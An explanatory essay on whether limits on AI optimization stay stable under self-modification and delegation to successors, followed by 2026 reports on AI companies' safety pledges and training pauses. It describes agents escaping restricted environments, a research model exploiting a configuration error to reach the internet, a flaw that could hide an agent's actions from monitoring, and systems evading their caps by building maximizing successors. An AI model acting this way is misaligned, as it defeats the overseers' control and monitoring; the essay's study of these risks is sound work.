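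Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or change itself, in ways that preserve how it thinks in that respect. A satisficer isn't stable in this way because it would approve a satisficing successor but might also approve a maximizing one. A program that maximizes paperclips is stable in its goal, since a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. Reflective stability is therefore only worth having in a system whose limits and goals are good.

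A target with an upper limit, like the aspirations that Dima and colleagues designed, blocks Armstrong's argument because a maximizer would overshoot it. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) makes this point but warns that such an agent may still rewrite itself as something else. Suppose it aims for an expected score between 4 and 6, and chance will remove one of three options worth 0, 4 and 11. If it loses the 11, it can't get above 4. It can avoid this problem by committing beforehand to pick 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, which gives an average of 5. These choices are circular, so the agent hasn't become a maximizer, but it isn't stable either.

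### Limits that cover successors

A designer who wants a limit to last has to apply it to everything the system starts. Suppose a program may pick only the best-rated of four proposed visits. It could have a second program supply the four proposals, each the best of a separate 1,000. The first program would keep to its limit but in effect choose the best of 4,000. If one visit in 50 involved sweets, it would almost certainly choose sweets.

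*Mild optimization*, a reference article on designs that avoid trying too hard, argues that optimization by a successor should count against the original system's limit, even if building the successor took hardly any effort. Delegating to an equally limited system could still be acceptable. In the home-care example, the designer can measure optimization by counting attempts, but she would need another measure for a successor that found the sweets by reasoning. Forbidding the system to edit its own code isn't enough, because the system can add optimization elsewhere, for example by writing a plan that tells another program to pick the top-ranked option.

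A quantilizer rarely hands its task to a maximizer if people rarely do, and MIRI sees this as a possible advantage over satisficing. But people who write software often hand problems to optimizing programs. If one in 20 of their plans involves this, a 0.1-quantilizer could do it half the time, so the designer would have to remove those plans from the base distribution.

### Whether advanced systems tidy their goals

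In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a broader reason to doubt that limits will last. He argued that a system able to change itself will make its goals explicit so that its later versions still serve them. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and draughts, it will need to weigh them against each other. It can do this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score.

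Omohundro also appealed to a theorem that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximizes some expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until she runs out of petrol and be no better off by her own standards. Economic rivals exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but he expected that a system that examines its own code would look for all its weaknesses and remove them if this didn't take too many resources.

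Omohundro's argument applies to caps only if a cap is a weakness of this kind. The kitchen program that scores 1 for delivering 1,000 meals has a utility function that is both capped and consistent. Omohundro thought that systems would protect their utility functions in all but a few odd cases, so by his reasoning this cap would last. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) supports this view with a proof that an agent won't modify itself if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current utility function. Agents that don't foresee the effects may change themselves by accident, and agents that care only about their score at each moment have an incentive to change themselves.

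A cap on a system's score may last without restraining the system's effort. The kitchen program had this kind of cap, which led it to take over the delivery vans. A cap on how a system chooses does restrain its effort but may not last. Armstrong's satisficer, for example, can drop its limit and keep its goal, because the limit isn't part of its utility function.

Other researchers doubt that systems face much pressure to become maximizers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a decision rule that protects an agent from exploitation over a series of choices, even if the agent can't rank all its options. It also cites an argument that acting as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers systems with absolute constraints, which no amount of benefit can outweigh. It argues that the pressure to drop these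 constraints depends on training with rewards based only on outcomes, and that designers can train systems differently. A designer could make "never remove the limit" such a constraint, though she would still have to check that the training had worked. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions whether capable systems would try to improve themselves at all.

Omohundro also predicted that systems would treat barriers as problems to solve. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is good evidence that such agents can get around external barriers, but weaker evidence that they would do so without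 being told to. It doesn't show any agent changing how it makes decisions.

### Why the reason for a cap matters

One of Armstrong's readers compared his satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. A benefactor who believes that more well-being is always better, but aims only for enough, is in a similar position. Every benefit above the cap gives her a reason to raise it, so the cap lasts only while something else outweighs that reason.

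| Why the woman stops at three evenings | What would give her a reason to do more |
|---|---|
| More visits would exhaust her | She moves next door, and visiting becomes easy |
| More help would weaken her neighbour | The neighbour keeps her strength despite extra help |
| She doesn't trust her own judgement of what helps | She finds a reliable way to check |
| The neighbour has asked her not to come more often | The neighbour changes her mind |
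| The neighbour has enough, and there is no reason to give anyone more | The neighbour falls below the line |

Someone who holds the view in the last row has no standing reason to raise the cap. She would stop even if extra help required no sacrifice, carried no risk and was welcome. But this view is stronger than the usual sufficientarian one. Crisp and Benbaji give priority to people below the line and still see reasons to benefit those above it, so they would raise the cap once nobody below the line needed help. The line can also rise if the woman defines "enough" by what her neighbour calls enough.

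The strict view is stable because it holds that the concert ticket gives no reason to act, which is hard to believe. A cap that responds to evidence is more reasonable, but bad evidence can weaken it more easily. Suppose the woman adopted her rule because she misjudges when extra help is useful. When she feels sure a fourth evening would help, she is right 60% of the time, for a gain of 2 points, and wrong 40% of the time, for a loss of 5. The average result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8. She should keep to three evenings even though each exception looks worthwhile at the time. To change the rule, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on that judgement, such as how far her neighbour can walk.

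### Rivals without a cap

Suppose two home-care companies use the invented ratings from earlier. One quantilizes at q = 0.5 and gets an average rating of 4.29 and an average benefit of 7.28. The other maximizes and gets a rating of 4.90 and a benefit of 2. Families who compare only ratings will choose the second company, and the first may have to drop its cap or close. If families could see how well each company's clients walk after three months, competition would favour the cap.

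People can also argue that the cap no longer does any good because rivals will go ahead anyway. Suppose research on the modified virus carries a 3% risk of an escape, and a neighbouring country will do the research whatever the region decides. If the region does it too, the chance of at least one escape rises to about 5.9%, so its ban still removes almost three percentage points of risk. Dropping the ban makes people safer only if the region would work more carefully and its work would lead the neighbour to stop. If the region's research carried a 1% risk and the neighbour stopped, the total risk would fall from 3% to 1%. A careful competitor who argues that someone worse will otherwise win has to show that its own work would replace the rival's rather than add to it.

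### Pledges and pauses in 2026

AI companies have faced this problem with the limits they set on developing their own models. Those limits concern safety rather than how much good to do, but they show what happens to voluntary restraint when companies compete.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had removed the pledge that month. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change made any pause depend openly on rivals' progress as well as on the danger.

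Both leading companies nevertheless held back some work that summer, after their systems had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI paused for two weeks any training aimed at deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

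In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after fixing the flaws its test agents found and restricting internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns.

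A pause hasn't failed if it ends once its purpose is met, but OpenAI decided for itself when that was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

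On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, and on 3 December it still planned to start training in January (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Anthropic therefore still exercised restraint after removing its pledge in February, but the removal had left it free to decide each time whether to do so.

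The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year in which all progress stopped for six weeks would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously react badly to it. But the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, and we can't tell from one day's price change why people bought.

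Amodei also called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Such a law would be closer to a stable cap than a pledge, because no company could lift it alone and domestic rivals would all face the same limit. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept working, a six-week delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of a lead that size.
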